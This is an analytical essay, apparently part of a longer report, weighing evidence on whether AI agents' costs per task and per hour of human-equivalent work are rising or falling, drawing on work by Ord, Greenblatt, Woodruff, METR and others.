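Zhu tested how much contamination matters by removing the benchmarks that showed signs of it. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the price index shifted by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the estimated decline of 0.73. The index changed more because it depends on the distances between models as well as their order. A benchmark can therefore be good enough for choosing a model and still give a badly wrong price trend.

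Another objection is that companies may be selling at a loss. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors' money lets AI companies subsidize their users, and suggested that the decline would look much flatter if those losses were included. Subsidies could well distort individual prices, but they are unlikely to explain the trend, because a company that starts selling at half its cost halves its price once, not every year. Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute costs, though only a rough guide, also rose between late 2025 and mid-2026, whereas growing subsidies would be expected to lower it.

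The biggest gap in the evidence is on long agentic tasks. Roodman's five benchmarks consist of mathematics, science questions and games. Gundlach and colleagues included SWE-bench Verified, but had only 13 best-value data points for it, and very few of its tasks are long. Small models could fall further behind larger ones on long tasks than on short questions, because an error at any step can spoil the result. If so, the cheapest model able to do a long task would be fairly large, and the cost of that task would fall more slowly.

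Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that benchmarks measure only the price of thinking. The cost of finished work also includes retries, the scaffold and a person to approve the result, and the reader expected this total to fall much more slowly. In the earlier example of a two-hour task with human review, making inference ten times cheaper would lower the total only from $24 to $20.40.

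## The argument that frontier agents cost more per hour of work

Old tasks can get cheaper every year while the hardest new ones get more expensive. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) goes further and argues that the best agents may be getting more expensive even per hour of the human work they replace. If so, some of the growth in METR's time horizons comes from spending that few customers could afford, and the trend is a poor guide to when businesses will hand long tasks to agents.

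### From more compute to a higher hourly cost

Ord begins by noting that, over the seven years of METR's trend, the number of parameters in leading models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold. If models used all their parameters for every token, computation per task would have grown 400 million-fold. The time horizon grew only about 4,000-fold, from GPT-2's two seconds to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. For the cost per hour of task length to stay constant, each unit of computation would have had to become about 100,000 times cheaper.

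That comparison is too crude to prove a rise. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. GPT-2's work also cost next to nothing, so the hourly cost could rise a long way before it mattered. Ord notes that researchers have made huge efficiency gains, and says only that exponential growth in cost is plausible.

The hourly cost is then *C*/*h*, where *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon in human hours and *C* is the cost of an attempt at a task of that length.

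The hourly cost rises only if *C* doubles faster than *h*. With doubling times of *D*_C and *D*_h months, it changes each year by a factor of

2^(12/*D*_C − 12/*D*_h)

If the cost of a frontier task doubles every six months, it grows fourfold a year. At that rate, the hourly cost rises by 22% a year if the horizon doubles every seven months, but halves each year if the horizon doubles every four months.

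Hourly cost is calculated per attempt, including attempts that fail. At the 50% horizon, a model succeeds on about half its attempts, so a completed task costs about twice as much as an attempt. This factor is the same for every model, so it raises the cost estimates without changing their trend.

### Sweet spots and saturation points

Ord first asked METR for its spending on each model, hoping to plot it against release dates. METR explained that its total spending doesn't show how much was needed to reach a given horizon, because it sometimes spends just enough to reach a model's plateau and sometimes many times more.

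Ord turned instead to a chart on METR's page about GPT-5, which plots time horizon against dollars for several agents (counting unfinished runs as failures) and for human professionals. Both axes are logarithmic, which makes hourly cost easy to see. Rearranging the definition gives

log(*h*) = log(*C*) − log(hourly cost)

so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Lines further left mean cheaper work. For each agent, Ord found the leftmost line that still touches its curve, and named the point of contact the sweet spot. It is the agent's lowest hourly cost.

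An invented agent shows how this works:

| Spending | Time horizon | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 minutes | $6.00 |
| $2 | 40 minutes | $3.00 |
| $4 | 60 minutes | $4.00 |
| $8 | 66 minutes | $7.27 |
| $16 | 70 minutes | $13.71 |

The sweet spot, where the average return per dollar peaks, is at about $2. Below that, the horizon grows proportionally faster than spending, and above it, more slowly. Ord describes the sweet spot as the point where diminishing marginal returns set in, which is slightly inaccurate because the return on an extra dollar starts to fall earlier.

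METR's headline horizons come from much further along the curve, so Ord also defined a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. At saturation, a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. The hypothetical agent reaches this point at around $8.

Ord admits that the threshold of a tenth is arbitrary. Where the slope is a tenth, doubling the spending lengthens the horizon by about 7% and raises the hourly cost by 87%, so a slightly different threshold could change a model's hourly cost a great deal.

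These are the main figures from the chart:

| | Hourly cost at the sweet spot | Hourly cost near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | – | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |

A human professional costs at best $120 an hour on the same chart. OpenAI's o3 costs $350 an hour at a horizon of an hour and a half, which implies spending of about $525. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour at a 45-minute horizon and $120 an hour at two hours. Its total spending therefore rises from roughly $10 to $240, or 25 times as much for a horizon 2.7 times as long.

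Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Horizons differed by a factor of about 15, while hourly costs at the sweet spots differed by a factor of 100. Ord saw this as "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that some models now cost about as much as people. If so, part of METR's trend would depend on unsustainable spending, and practical use would increasingly lag behind the trend.

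Ord lists several weaknesses in the analysis. It needs a larger and more representative set of models. The jumps at the end of some curves make the saturation points hard to place. The prices for OpenAI's models look suspicious. Ord also wants to see hourly cost plotted against release date, with calculated trend lines and correlations.

### Doubtful prices and few models

The suspicion about prices was justified, because METR had estimated the cost of o3 and GPT-5 from the token prices of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. Ord guessed that these models might be several times cheaper at the correct prices.

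A price correction moves a whole curve to the left without changing its shape. If the true prices were a fifth of those used, o3 would cost $8 an hour at its sweet spot and $70 near its limit, and GPT-5 would cost $24 near its limit. Both would be cheaper than the human at every point in the table. The pattern would weaken but remain, because the range of sweet-spot costs would shrink from 100-fold to 20-fold.

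METR's later chart for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max avoids the price problem because it counts tokens instead of dollars, and it covers more models. Ord found the same association in this chart, with longer horizons going with greater token use. The gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others was smaller, which also suggests that the original dollar figures were too high. But token prices differ between models, so this chart can't confirm a trend in hourly cost.

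Ord based the trend on a handful of points judged by eye. Ord called the correlation at the sweet spots "weak, but clear" and gave no coefficient. Grok 4 doesn't fit the trend well, since its lowest hourly cost was the same as that of the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. The plots also have horizon rather than date on one axis, so they could show a pattern even if nothing changed over time. For example, a company would produce this kind of correlation by releasing a cheap, weak model and an expensive, strong one on the same day.

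Random errors in METR's horizon estimates are unlikely to explain the rising trend Ord found. The horizon is the divisor in the hourly cost, so overestimating a model's horizon also makes its hourly cost look lower. Such errors would therefore tend to make hourly cost appear to fall as horizons lengthen.

The charts also leave out later price falls, as Epoch AI pointed out in its response. Those falls limit how much a rising launch price would delay practical use. If the hourly cost at launch doubled every year, and the cost of any given task then fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman measured, each year's frontier tasks would take about three months longer to reach an affordable price than the previous year's. With a fivefold annual fall, the extra wait would be about five months. The lag behind METR's trend would keep growing, as Ord predicts, but slowly. It would grow faster if long agentic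 tasks get cheaper more slowly than the short questions used to estimate these rates.

### A spending cap is not a price

Even with better prices and more models, Ord's method would not give the hourly cost of any actual group of tasks. It divides the spending cap needed for a given horizon by that horizon. The cap, shown on the horizontal axis of METR's chart, is the most an agent may spend on any one task, and most runs end well below it.

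A reply to Ord's essay made this objection using METR's records of individual runs. When GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29. Ord's method needs a cap of more than $10 to get a time horizon in that range. For a task of an hour and a half, the measured cost is 86 cents an hour, while the cap gives at least $6.67 an hour, nearly eight times as much.

The gap arises because METR fits its curve to tasks of all lengths. An agent with a two-hour horizon also solves some eight-hour tasks, and those successes raise the estimated horizon. Suppose each solved task costs $1 per hour of its length. With a $4 cap, the eight-hour successes, at $8 each, would count as failures, and the horizon might fall to an hour and a half. The cap would have to be $8 to restore the two-hour horizon. Ord's method then gives $4 an hour, even though every solved task cost $1 an hour.

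The records for GPT-5 show this. To find which task lengths were extending the horizon as the cap rose, the reply's author removed the newly successful runs from one length group at a time and refitted the curve. Below $1, most of the growth came from tasks under 16 minutes. Above $10, it came mainly from tasks of four to sixteen hours, which pushed the horizon from about two hours toward three and a half. METR had revised its estimate for GPT-5 upward since publishing the original chart. So the expensive end of Ord's curve reflects the price of very long tasks divided by a much shorter horizon.

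The cap method gave hourly costs of $5 to $59 across several models, 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of solved tasks near each model's horizon. The reply used a simpler end point than Ord's saturation point: the cap at which a model reaches 95% of its full horizon. Both figures used the same price estimates, so the o1 prices can't explain the difference.

How much the overstatement varies between models matters more for Ord's argument than how large it is. If every figure were 20 times too high, correcting them would lower the trend but leave it just as steep. But the overstatement varies sevenfold between models, so two agents that both actually cost $1 an hour could appear on the chart at $9 and $64. With so few models, this variation is enough to create or hide a trend. Sweet spots probably have the same problem, because reaching even a short horizon requires some successes on longer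 tasks, but it may be less severe.

*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) shows how easily readers mistake a cap on cost for the actual cost. The economist Basil Halperin had traced GPT-5's curve and asked what a one-minute task at 99% reliability would cost if a 70-minute task at 50% reliability cost $100. Ord answered $1.43, one seventieth of $100, which follows if cost is proportional to task length. But if the $100 is a cap, the average 70-minute task costs much less than $100, and the one-minute task costs much less than $1.43.

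The $1.29 figure understates the cost of a completed task because it leaves out failed runs. At a 50% success rate, the user pays for one failure per success on average. If a failure costs the same as a success, a completed task costs $2.58. If every failure used up a $10 cap, a completed task would cost $11.29, and the cap would be a fairly good estimate.

The lower figure is probably closer to the truth for most models. In Liu and Han's study of scaffolds, most failed attempts ended because the model stopped on its own, and in the reply to Ord, including failures barely changed the median cost for most models. Including them did raise the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3, so the overstatement may be smaller for o3, the most expensive model in Ord's analysis. A median can also hide a minority of very expensive failures. Anyone budgeting for agents would need the mean cost of all attempts,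 which is not the main measure in either analysis.

### Larger tasks or more spending per hour

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026) separates two reasons why an agent may cost more. It may be doing work that would also take a person longer, or it may be spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same work. Only the second brings agents closer to being uneconomic.

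Ord already makes this separation by dividing cost by human hours. He and Greenblatt differ mainly on the facts. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models doing longer tasks at about the same fraction of human cost, with some exceptions, such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The curves in the post are invented for illustration, so they are not evidence against Ord's trend.

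Greenblatt does give an example of how Ord's worry could play out. In fields where answers are easy to check, extra compute can keep helping at poor rates, perhaps doubling the horizon for every eightfold increase in spending. Each doubling would then quadruple the hourly cost. Horizons could keep growing that way for a while, but after three doublings an agent that began at 3% of human cost would cost nearly twice as much as a person.

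Ord replied in the comments that some curves on METR's chart rise much faster at first than Greenblatt had assumed. Their initial slope is 5 or more, so doubling the spending multiplies the horizon by at least 32. Greenblatt answered that the curves come from cutting runs off early, so they don't show the best horizon that any setup could achieve at each price (the Pareto frontier). Ord accepted this.

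The concession especially affects the sweet spots. An agent that planned for a small budget would probably do better at the left end of the chart, which would reduce its lowest hourly cost. The steep early slope may also be partly artificial, because a run that stops before the agent submits anything counts as a complete failure.

Ord also replied that the hourly cost at sweet spots and saturation points can rise even when a new model beats the old one at every level of spending. This is true of saturation points. Suppose an old model reaches its limit at one hour of work for $5, while a new model does the same work for $3 and reaches its limit at four hours for $40. The new model is cheaper on the old task, but the hourly cost at the limit has doubled from $5 to $10.

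If a new model achieves a longer horizon than the old one at every budget, it does so at the old model's sweet spot, the budget where hourly cost is lowest, so the new model's lowest hourly cost must be lower. A rising sweet-spot cost therefore means that the new model is worse than the old one at some small budgets. Ord found such cases, with o1 beating both o3 and GPT-5 when the token budget was small. A customer with short tasks could avoid the increase by continuing to use the older model, as long as it stays on sale at the same price.

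### What remains of the argument

In the discussion thread with Tremlett that February, Ord called the result "weak evidence of a noisy trend", whereas the essay had called it "moderate evidence". In another comment, Ord agreed that the data was enough to raise the question but not to answer it. Ord also commented on a draft of the reply about spending caps, but does not seem to have answered its main objection in public. As of November 2026, Ord's more recent forum comments deal with other matters.

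The chart therefore gives little support to the claim that hourly costs are rising exponentially, because the price error and the cap error both inflate its figures, and do so unevenly. The claim that agents cost about as much as people is even weaker. At $120 an hour, a person costs $180 for a 90-minute task. GPT-5's median success on tasks of about that length cost $1.29. Even the pessimistic figure of $11.29, which assumes every failure runs to a $10 cap, is only 6% of the human price.

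Ord's warning about the METR trend itself holds up better. A time horizon measured without regard to cost can grow because evaluators spend more, and readers can't tell from the horizon alone how much of the growth came from that spending. In the discussion thread, Ord expected higher spending to help keep horizons rising, and he thought an appreciable slowdown in AI progress was more likely from 2027 than in 2026.

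But spending can't fully explain longer horizons. In its review of ability measures, METR says there is some reason to think new models make possible results that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price. It cites the finding by McFadyen and colleagues that gains between generations came mainly from handling more tasks, and handling them more reliably, rather than from using fewer tokens. In its response to Ord, Epoch AI makes a related point about reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. This training lets models do previously impossible tasks, but largely by making long runs productive, so customers still pay for the extra steps.

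The diminishing returns on each curve are also real, although the dollar amounts are unreliable. Once an agent nears its limit, a longer horizon depends on rare successes on very long tasks. A user who wants those successes has to let some runs become expensive, so the cap is useful to them as the amount at risk on each attempt. Ord has since suggested that returns may fall a little further when a model's reasoning no longer fits in its context window and the scaffold has to compact it.

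Whether a higher hourly cost would matter depends on the customer's alternatives. In the same thread, the METR researcher Ben West questioned the assumption that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. If a finished week-long project is worth more than forty separate one-hour jobs, a customer might accept a higher hourly cost for it. But if a person is available to do the same project, the agent still has to be cheaper, faster or better than that person.

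## The argument that cost has not risen relative to human labour

Higher AI costs matter most if they rise faster than the cost of the alternative, which is usually human labour. In February 2026, Greenblatt therefore distinguished between spending more on larger tasks and spending more as a share of human cost.

Greenblatt's invented curves illustrate how to tell the two apart. The first chart plots time horizon against budget, with both axes logarithmic. Human labour is a straight line with a slope of 1, because a task that takes twice as long costs twice as much in wages. Greenblatt expects an agent's curve to start with roughly the same slope, then flatten as extra spending achieves less and less. A better model's curve is slightly further to the left and stays straight for longer.

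The second chart divides the budget by the human cost of the task. The straight part of each curve becomes nearly vertical because the horizon grows while the agent's cost stays at the same percentage of the human cost. When a new model reaches longer tasks at the same low percentage, Greenblatt attributes the gain to larger tasks. "Inference scaling" refers to gains that require a higher percentage. Those gains are limited because an agent that costs 3% as much as a person can become only about 33 times more expensive, relative to the person, before the person is cheaper.

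The straight part of the curve reflects an assumption that an agent's cost grows roughly in proportion to task size. One reader of the post doubted this for ordinary engineering, where much of a four-hour task is working out what needs to be done. An engineer who knows the code and its users rules out bad approaches early, while an agent without that knowledge explores many more of them. If the reader is right, cost grows faster than task length on poorly specified work, and benchmarks understate the cost of using agents in most offices.

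### Which bills rise and which fall

In the opening example, the cost of a two-hour task fell from $10 to $2 while the longest feasible task grew from two hours to 20. Suppose both changes happen within a year, which is realistic given the estimates for short questions and the recent growth of METR's horizons.

The bill for the 20-hour task, and how it compares with the pay of a person who charges $50 an hour, depend on how steeply cost rises with length:

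| | Bill for the longest task | Cost per human hour | Share of the person's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today (2 hours) | $10 | $5 | 10% |
| Next year (20 hours), if ten times the length costs 5 times as much | $10 | $0.50 | 1% |
| 10 times as much | $20 | $1 | 2% |
| 50 times as much | $100 | $5 | 10% |
| 100 times as much | $200 | $10 | 20% |

The cost of the old task falls by 80% in every row. The cost of the longest task rises if ten times the length multiplies cost by more than 5, but its cost relative to a person rises only if the multiple is more than 50. If the multiple is between 5 and 50, frontier tasks are getting more expensive and agents are also getting cheaper compared with people.

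The earlier rereading example gives some idea of where real agents fall. Going from 50 to 500 steps without compaction multiplies the cost of a run by 27 at Fable 5.2's cached price, by 51 if cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, and by 83 without caching. Compaction would lower all three figures. In this example, an agent with good caching would therefore become cheaper relative to a person, but one without it could become more expensive.

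A company's total spending can rise even when the cost per hour of work does not. If cost is proportional to task length, a company that replaces a hundred two-hour jobs with a hundred 20-hour jobs sees its bill rise from $1,000 to $10,000, but it also gets ten times as much work done.

### Redwood's measurement

Another reader of Greenblatt's post suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons. Six weeks later, on March 27, 2026, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, which had published the post, released *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, Anders Cairns Woodruff's analysis of METR's public data. The analysis also contains the objection to Ord's use of spending caps.

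Woodruff calculates a cost ratio for each successful run:

cost ratio = tokens used × average token price ÷ human cost of the task

The average price is the midpoint between the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The human cost comes from METR's data. If a model charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, its average price is $6 per million tokens. A run of one million tokens then costs $6, so the cost ratio is 3% for a task that would cost $200 in wages.

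Woodruff leaves out tasks shorter than 90 seconds, most of which METR ran in a different scaffold. The analysis also uses METR's weights, which keep a large family of similar tasks from dominating the result.

Woodruff tests whether better models cost more relative to people by looking at the tasks each model solved that were between about a fifth shorter and a quarter longer than its 50% horizon. For a two-hour horizon, that means tasks of roughly 95 to 150 minutes. The median ratio of model cost to human cost is about 3% for the frontier models of early 2026, with no upward trend as horizons grow from minutes to hours. Halving or doubling the width of the band does not change the trend. There is no upward trend at the 80% horizon either, although o1-preview and o1 are notably more expensive there.

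METR had reported a similar result a year earlier. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) priced human work at $143.61 an hour, based on the average pay of a mid-level engineer at Google. More than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than 10% of what it would have cost to pay a person for the same task.

Frontier tasks can become more expensive even if the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays flat. If an agent always costs 3% as much as a person on tasks at its horizon, the cost of a frontier task grows as fast as the horizon, which means more than tenfold a year at recent rates. Woodruff's result is therefore compatible with Ord's observation that frontier tasks cost far more than they used to. It contradicts only the claim that the hourly cost has also risen.

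Woodruff next asks whether the longest successful runs are unusually expensive, since a few costly ones could lengthen a model's measured time horizon. Among successful runs, the ratio of AI cost to human cost does not rise with task length. If anything it declines, which Woodruff attributes to selection, because models solve few long tasks and those are probably the ones that happen to be cheap.

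If the ratio of inference cost to human labour cost is about 3% at every model's horizon and no lower on shorter tasks, then a new frontier model costs at least as much to run on last year's hardest tasks as last year's model did. The large declines in the cost of a fixed task must then come mostly from smaller models becoming able to do it. Epoch AI notes that Ord's data cover only models that were state of the art at release. The same is true of Woodruff's trend, so it leaves out the smaller models that can often do an old task for less than 3% of the human cost.

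### Horizons under a spending cap

Woodruff's last test asks how much slower progress would look to a customer who refuses to spend more than a small fraction of human cost. It combines two probabilities for tasks of a given length:

p(pass and affordable) = p(pass) × p(affordable, given a pass)

Woodruff uses one logistic curve for the chance that the agent solves the task, as in METR's own method, and another for the chance that a successful run costs less than the cap. The curves are separate because longer tasks are less likely to be solved, but successful runs on them are more likely to stay under the cap. Woodruff tried several shapes for the second curve and kept the one that best predicted data left out of the fit.

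The affordable 50% horizon is the longest task for which the product is at least one half. The table shows this horizon for an agent with an ordinary two-hour horizon and the typical slope from METR's original data. For simplicity, it assumes that the same share of successes is affordable at every task length.

| Successes that cost less than the cap | Pass rate needed | Affordable horizon |
|---|---|---|
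| 100% | 50% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 56% | 1 hour 33 minutes |
| 70% | 71% | 41 minutes |
| 50% | 100% | none |

A cost cap shortens an agent's horizon only a little if most of its successful runs cost less than the cap. Once half of them cost more, the agent has no affordable horizon, which is why stricter caps remove some models from the trend entirely.

Woodruff tested spending caps from a quarter to 1/32 of human cost. If a person charges $120 an hour, a cap of 1/32 allows $7.50 for a two-hour task. After 2024, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at 1/32. At 80% reliability, it doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months.

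Even if the cap caused the whole difference between doubling times of 3.0 and 3.3 months, it would matter little. The horizon would grow 12-fold a year instead of 16-fold, and a customer who kept to the cap would fall about five weeks further behind each year.

Leaving out models that exceed the cap makes the trend look smoother than the market was, because expensive new models don't appear on the chart. This is reasonable for a customer who can choose among models and only needs some recent model to meet the cap. It would mislead someone who wants to know what the most capable model costs.

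The cap is also a harsher test than necessary, because METR's agents could not plan for it. However, some tasks shorter than the "affordable horizon" may still exceed the cap. A five-minute task costs $10 in wages at $120 an hour, so its cap is 31 cents, and an agent with long instructions could spend much of that before doing anything useful.

### Counting the failures

Woodruff's main figures cover only successful runs, which tend to be cheap. The defense is that a failure does not reveal how much a success would have cost, and that a company can set a low cap and still get most of the successes. Adding the failures gives:

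ratio per completed task = success ratio + failure ratio × (1 − *p*)/*p*

Here *p* is the success rate, and the failure ratio is the average cost of a failed run divided by the human cost. At the 50% horizon, the success and failure ratios add together, so if failures cost as much as successes, 3% becomes 6%. A person would be cheaper only if the average failure cost more than 97% of the person's pay, or about 32 times as much as a success.

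Woodruff still finds no upward trend after including failed runs, which raise the median mainly for OpenAI's early reasoning models. However, a few very expensive failures can have little effect on a median.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 long command-line tasks, such as repairing a climate analysis or reconstructing a scientific program from its output, with up to three hours for each. Between 83% and 99% of every model's spending went to tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 of the 77 tasks, spending an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each one it didn't. Including failures, it spent $838 per solved task, more than eight times the average for the successes alone.

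If failures were as expensive relative to successes in Woodruff's data as in Li and colleagues' data, the ratio of AI to human cost per completed task would be about 23% instead of 3%. The 23% figure is probably too high. When an agent in Li and colleagues' benchmark said it was finished, the scaffold checked its work and made it continue if the work was wrong, so failing runs tended to use all three hours. The last hour accounted for 51% of spending but only 21% of solved tasks. Li and colleagues also charged full price for reread tokens, which inflates the cost of long runs most.

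The affordable horizon is more convincing than the 3% figure because a spending cap protects the customer against expensive failures. If the agent stops at 1/32 of human cost and succeeds at least half the time within that limit, a completed task costs at most 1/16 of human cost on average, even if every failed attempt reaches the cap. If the customer has the agent try each task once and gives the failures to a person, the total is at most 53% of what the person would charge for all the tasks, before the cost of checking.

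Selection affects the three findings differently. At each model's 50% horizon, the successes come from roughly the easier half of the attempts. This lowers the ratio of AI cost to human cost by a similar amount for every model, so it need not distort the trend. It would distort the trend if newer models spent relatively more on their failures.

Counting only successes distorts the comparison of short and long tasks much more, because the success rate changes with length. Suppose an agent's costs on ten one-hour tasks are 1%, 2% and so on up to 10% of human pay, and it solves the eight cheapest. The median cost ratio among its successes is 4.5%. Now suppose the ratios for ten eight-hour tasks are twice as high, from 2% to 20%, and the agent solves only the two cheapest. The median among successes is 3%, so the measured ratio has fallen by a third although the ratio across all tasks has doubled.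 Woodruff's data can show that expensive successes do not explain the longer time horizon, but it cannot show that long tasks in general are as cheap for agents, relative to human pay, as short ones.

Cost per task also depends on whether the customer needs the same job done correctly every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks and included the cost of failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest model per successful attempt, at 12.7 cents, but ranked third on total cost divided by the number of tasks a model passed all 20 times. GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth on the first measure to second on the other.

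### Tokens, prices and scaffolds

Woodruff had to fill several gaps in METR's data with assumptions. Some make agents look too expensive and others too cheap.

| Choice | Effect on the measured ratio | Possible effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out failures | Too low | Hides a rise if newer models waste more on failures |
| Using the median | Too low | Hides a rise if costs become more uneven |
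| Assuming equal input and output | Too high | Either direction, as the mix differs between models |
| Ignoring caching | Too high | Hides a decline, since longer runs reread more |
| Using OpenRouter's prices | Too high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hides a small rise |
| Mixing scaffolds | Unclear | Either direction |
| Using runs meant to show ability | Too high | Exaggerates a rise if newer models had looser budgets |

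The token assumptions can matter greatly because nearly all of an agent's tokens are input. At Fable 5.2's prices, the midpoint between the input and output rates is $24 per million tokens. Charging that rate for all 2.975 million tokens of the earlier 50-step run gives $71.40, compared with a real cost of $24.60 without caching and $2.65 with it. Woodruff's method would therefore overstate the cached cost 27-fold for the 50-step run, and 42-fold for the 100-step run. An agent whose true cost stayed constant relative to human labour could appear to get more expensive as its runs grew longer, which would work against Woodruff's conclusion.

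Woodruff compared the estimates with the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks and found them reasonably close. This agreement is hard to reconcile with a 27-fold error, so the tasks may have been short, or METR's totals may leave out some of the rereading.

Assuming an equal split between input and output could also bias the result in Woodruff's favor. Newer models reason at length and produce relatively more output, so the assumption overstates their cost less than it does for older models, which could hide a rise in cost. But if output costs five times as much as input, the assumption overstates the cost of a run that is mostly input by at most a factor of three. Horizons in the data grow from minutes to hours, so even a hidden threefold rise would be small compared with the growth in task length.

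OpenRouter listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $6 for input and $30 for output, twice Anthropic's own price. Woodruff used the same price for the older version of that model. Correcting this would halve the ratios of two early models and tilt the trend slightly upward.

Scaffolds are harder to correct for. METR chooses one for each model after testing on a small set of practice tasks, and Woodruff found no data that holds the scaffold fixed. The post argues that scaffolds would have to change costs many times over to affect the result. That is possible, since a scaffold that makes six calls per action could plausibly cost four times as much as a simple loop. But scaffolds could hide a steady rise only if METR had moved toward cheaper ones as models improved, and there is no sign of that.

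The more serious doubt is whether the argument has held since March 2026. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra on the same 77 tasks. The average attempt cost $67.60 with Sol and $397.16 with Astra. A person's pay for those tasks does not depend on the model, so the cost of an attempt relative to human labour rose almost sixfold. Astra solved 37 tasks, only five more than Sol, so the cost per solved task still rose from about $163 to $838.

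Astra used only 18% more tokens, so nearly all of the increase came from its higher price per token. Caching could change the gap considerably, and one pair of models is too few to establish a trend. Still, the comparison shows that cost relative to human labour can rise several-fold when a company releases a better model.

### What counts as the human cost

The human cost is just as uncertain as the AI cost. METR's human times come from newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers in the comparison by Kwa and colleagues. If the human cost were based on a maintainer earning the same wage, an AI-to-human cost ratio of 3% would become 15% to 54%.

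The ratio of agent cost to human cost also depends on wages. If the rate for human work in METR's public data is close to $143.61 an hour, the ratio for a company that pays $50 would be almost three times as high, at about 9%. Adjusting for both wages and familiarity with the code raises it to between 43% and 155%, so an agent could cost more than an inexpensive programmer who knows the code well. These adjustments raise the ratio for every model but don't change the trend, unless familiarity with a project saves relatively more time on long tasks than on short ones.

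A comparison that includes the cost of agents' failed attempts should also include the cost of human ones. METR bases its human times only on successful attempts, but on the longer tasks just 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. An employer who had paid for all of them would have spent considerably more per completed task than those times imply. Some attempts failed because METR encouraged people to give up on tasks they were unlikely to finish in a reasonable time, so the failure rate in a normal job would be lower.

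### How much room is left

If agents cost around 3% as much as people, companies could spend far more on each task and still save money. Woodruff argues that any progress gained this way would come on top of METR's trend, so agents could do long tasks sooner if companies spent more. Some customers might pay more for an agent than for a person, for example because the work is dangerous or secret, or because the agent is faster.

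But the gain could be modest. In Greenblatt's example of poor returns, where each doubling of the horizon quadruples the cost ratio, raising the ratio from 3% to 100% would add about two and a half doublings, or roughly eight months of progress at the pace in Woodruff's data. If failures raise the starting ratio to 23%, it would add only one doubling.

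## Open-ended work and everyday use

Cost ratios suit tasks that an agent either passes or fails, but much paid work has no pass mark. An engineer can nearly always make a program a little faster, and someone has to decide when further gains are no longer worth the money. For this kind of work, cost per completed task has to be replaced by cost per unit of improvement, such as the dollars needed to make a program 1% faster.

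### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a way to compare agents with people on such problems. It gives both the same budget and compares how much each improves the result. If *s*_A(*x*) is the agent's improvement after spending *x* dollars and *s*_H(*x*) is the human's, then

expenditure horizon = the largest *x* for which *s*_A(*x*) ≥ *s*_H(*x*)

The budget should include every cost, so computing time for experiments counts as well as tokens and wages.

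The table shows an invented agent next to a person who needs $2,500 for each 1% of speedup.

| Budget | Agent's speedup | Person's speedup | Cost of the agent's speedup if a person did it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.8% | 0.2% | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| $1,000 | 1.0% | 0.4% | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| $2,000 | 1.15% | 0.8% | $2,875 | $875 |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% | $3,000 | $0 |
| $5,000 | 1.25% | 2.0% | $3,125 | −$1,875 |

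The expenditure horizon is $3,000, but a sensible customer would stop the agent at around $1,000. The next $1,000 buys only 0.15%, or almost $6,700 per 1%, and a person would do the work for much less. METR calls the largest possible saving, here $1,500, the "cost saving". It considers the cost saving closer than the horizon to the agent's economic value, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

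At $500, this agent achieves four times as much as the person. Ten such runs would not add up to 8%, however, which METR explains with a model based on apple picking. An agent quickly picks the low apples but can't reach the high ones, so a second run finds little that the first one missed. A person is slower but can reach most of the tree. On RE-Bench and PaperBench, two earlier benchmarks of AI research tasks, agents were also ahead at small budgets and people at large ones.

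The model also predicts that an agent will do worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on. Earlier human work on the problem should not affect how the agent compares with a person. If agents come to beat people at every budget, the curves never cross and there is no expenditure horizon.

### What a 1% speedup costs a person

METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

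To estimate what the human work cost, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours, mostly on ideas that failed, to get a combined speedup of 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it, which gave 10 hours per 1%. The model's estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors' own, so METR multiplied the 10 hours by 1.58 to get about 16. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

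The cost of a 1% gain barely changed as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. This surprised METR, since the easy ideas should run out first and later gains should cost more.

The $2,500 figure is rough and probably too low. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours of work, while the model's estimate was about seven. METR also left out background thinking, which one contributor estimated at around 500 hours over the year. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the interview average of 24 hours of direct work per record.

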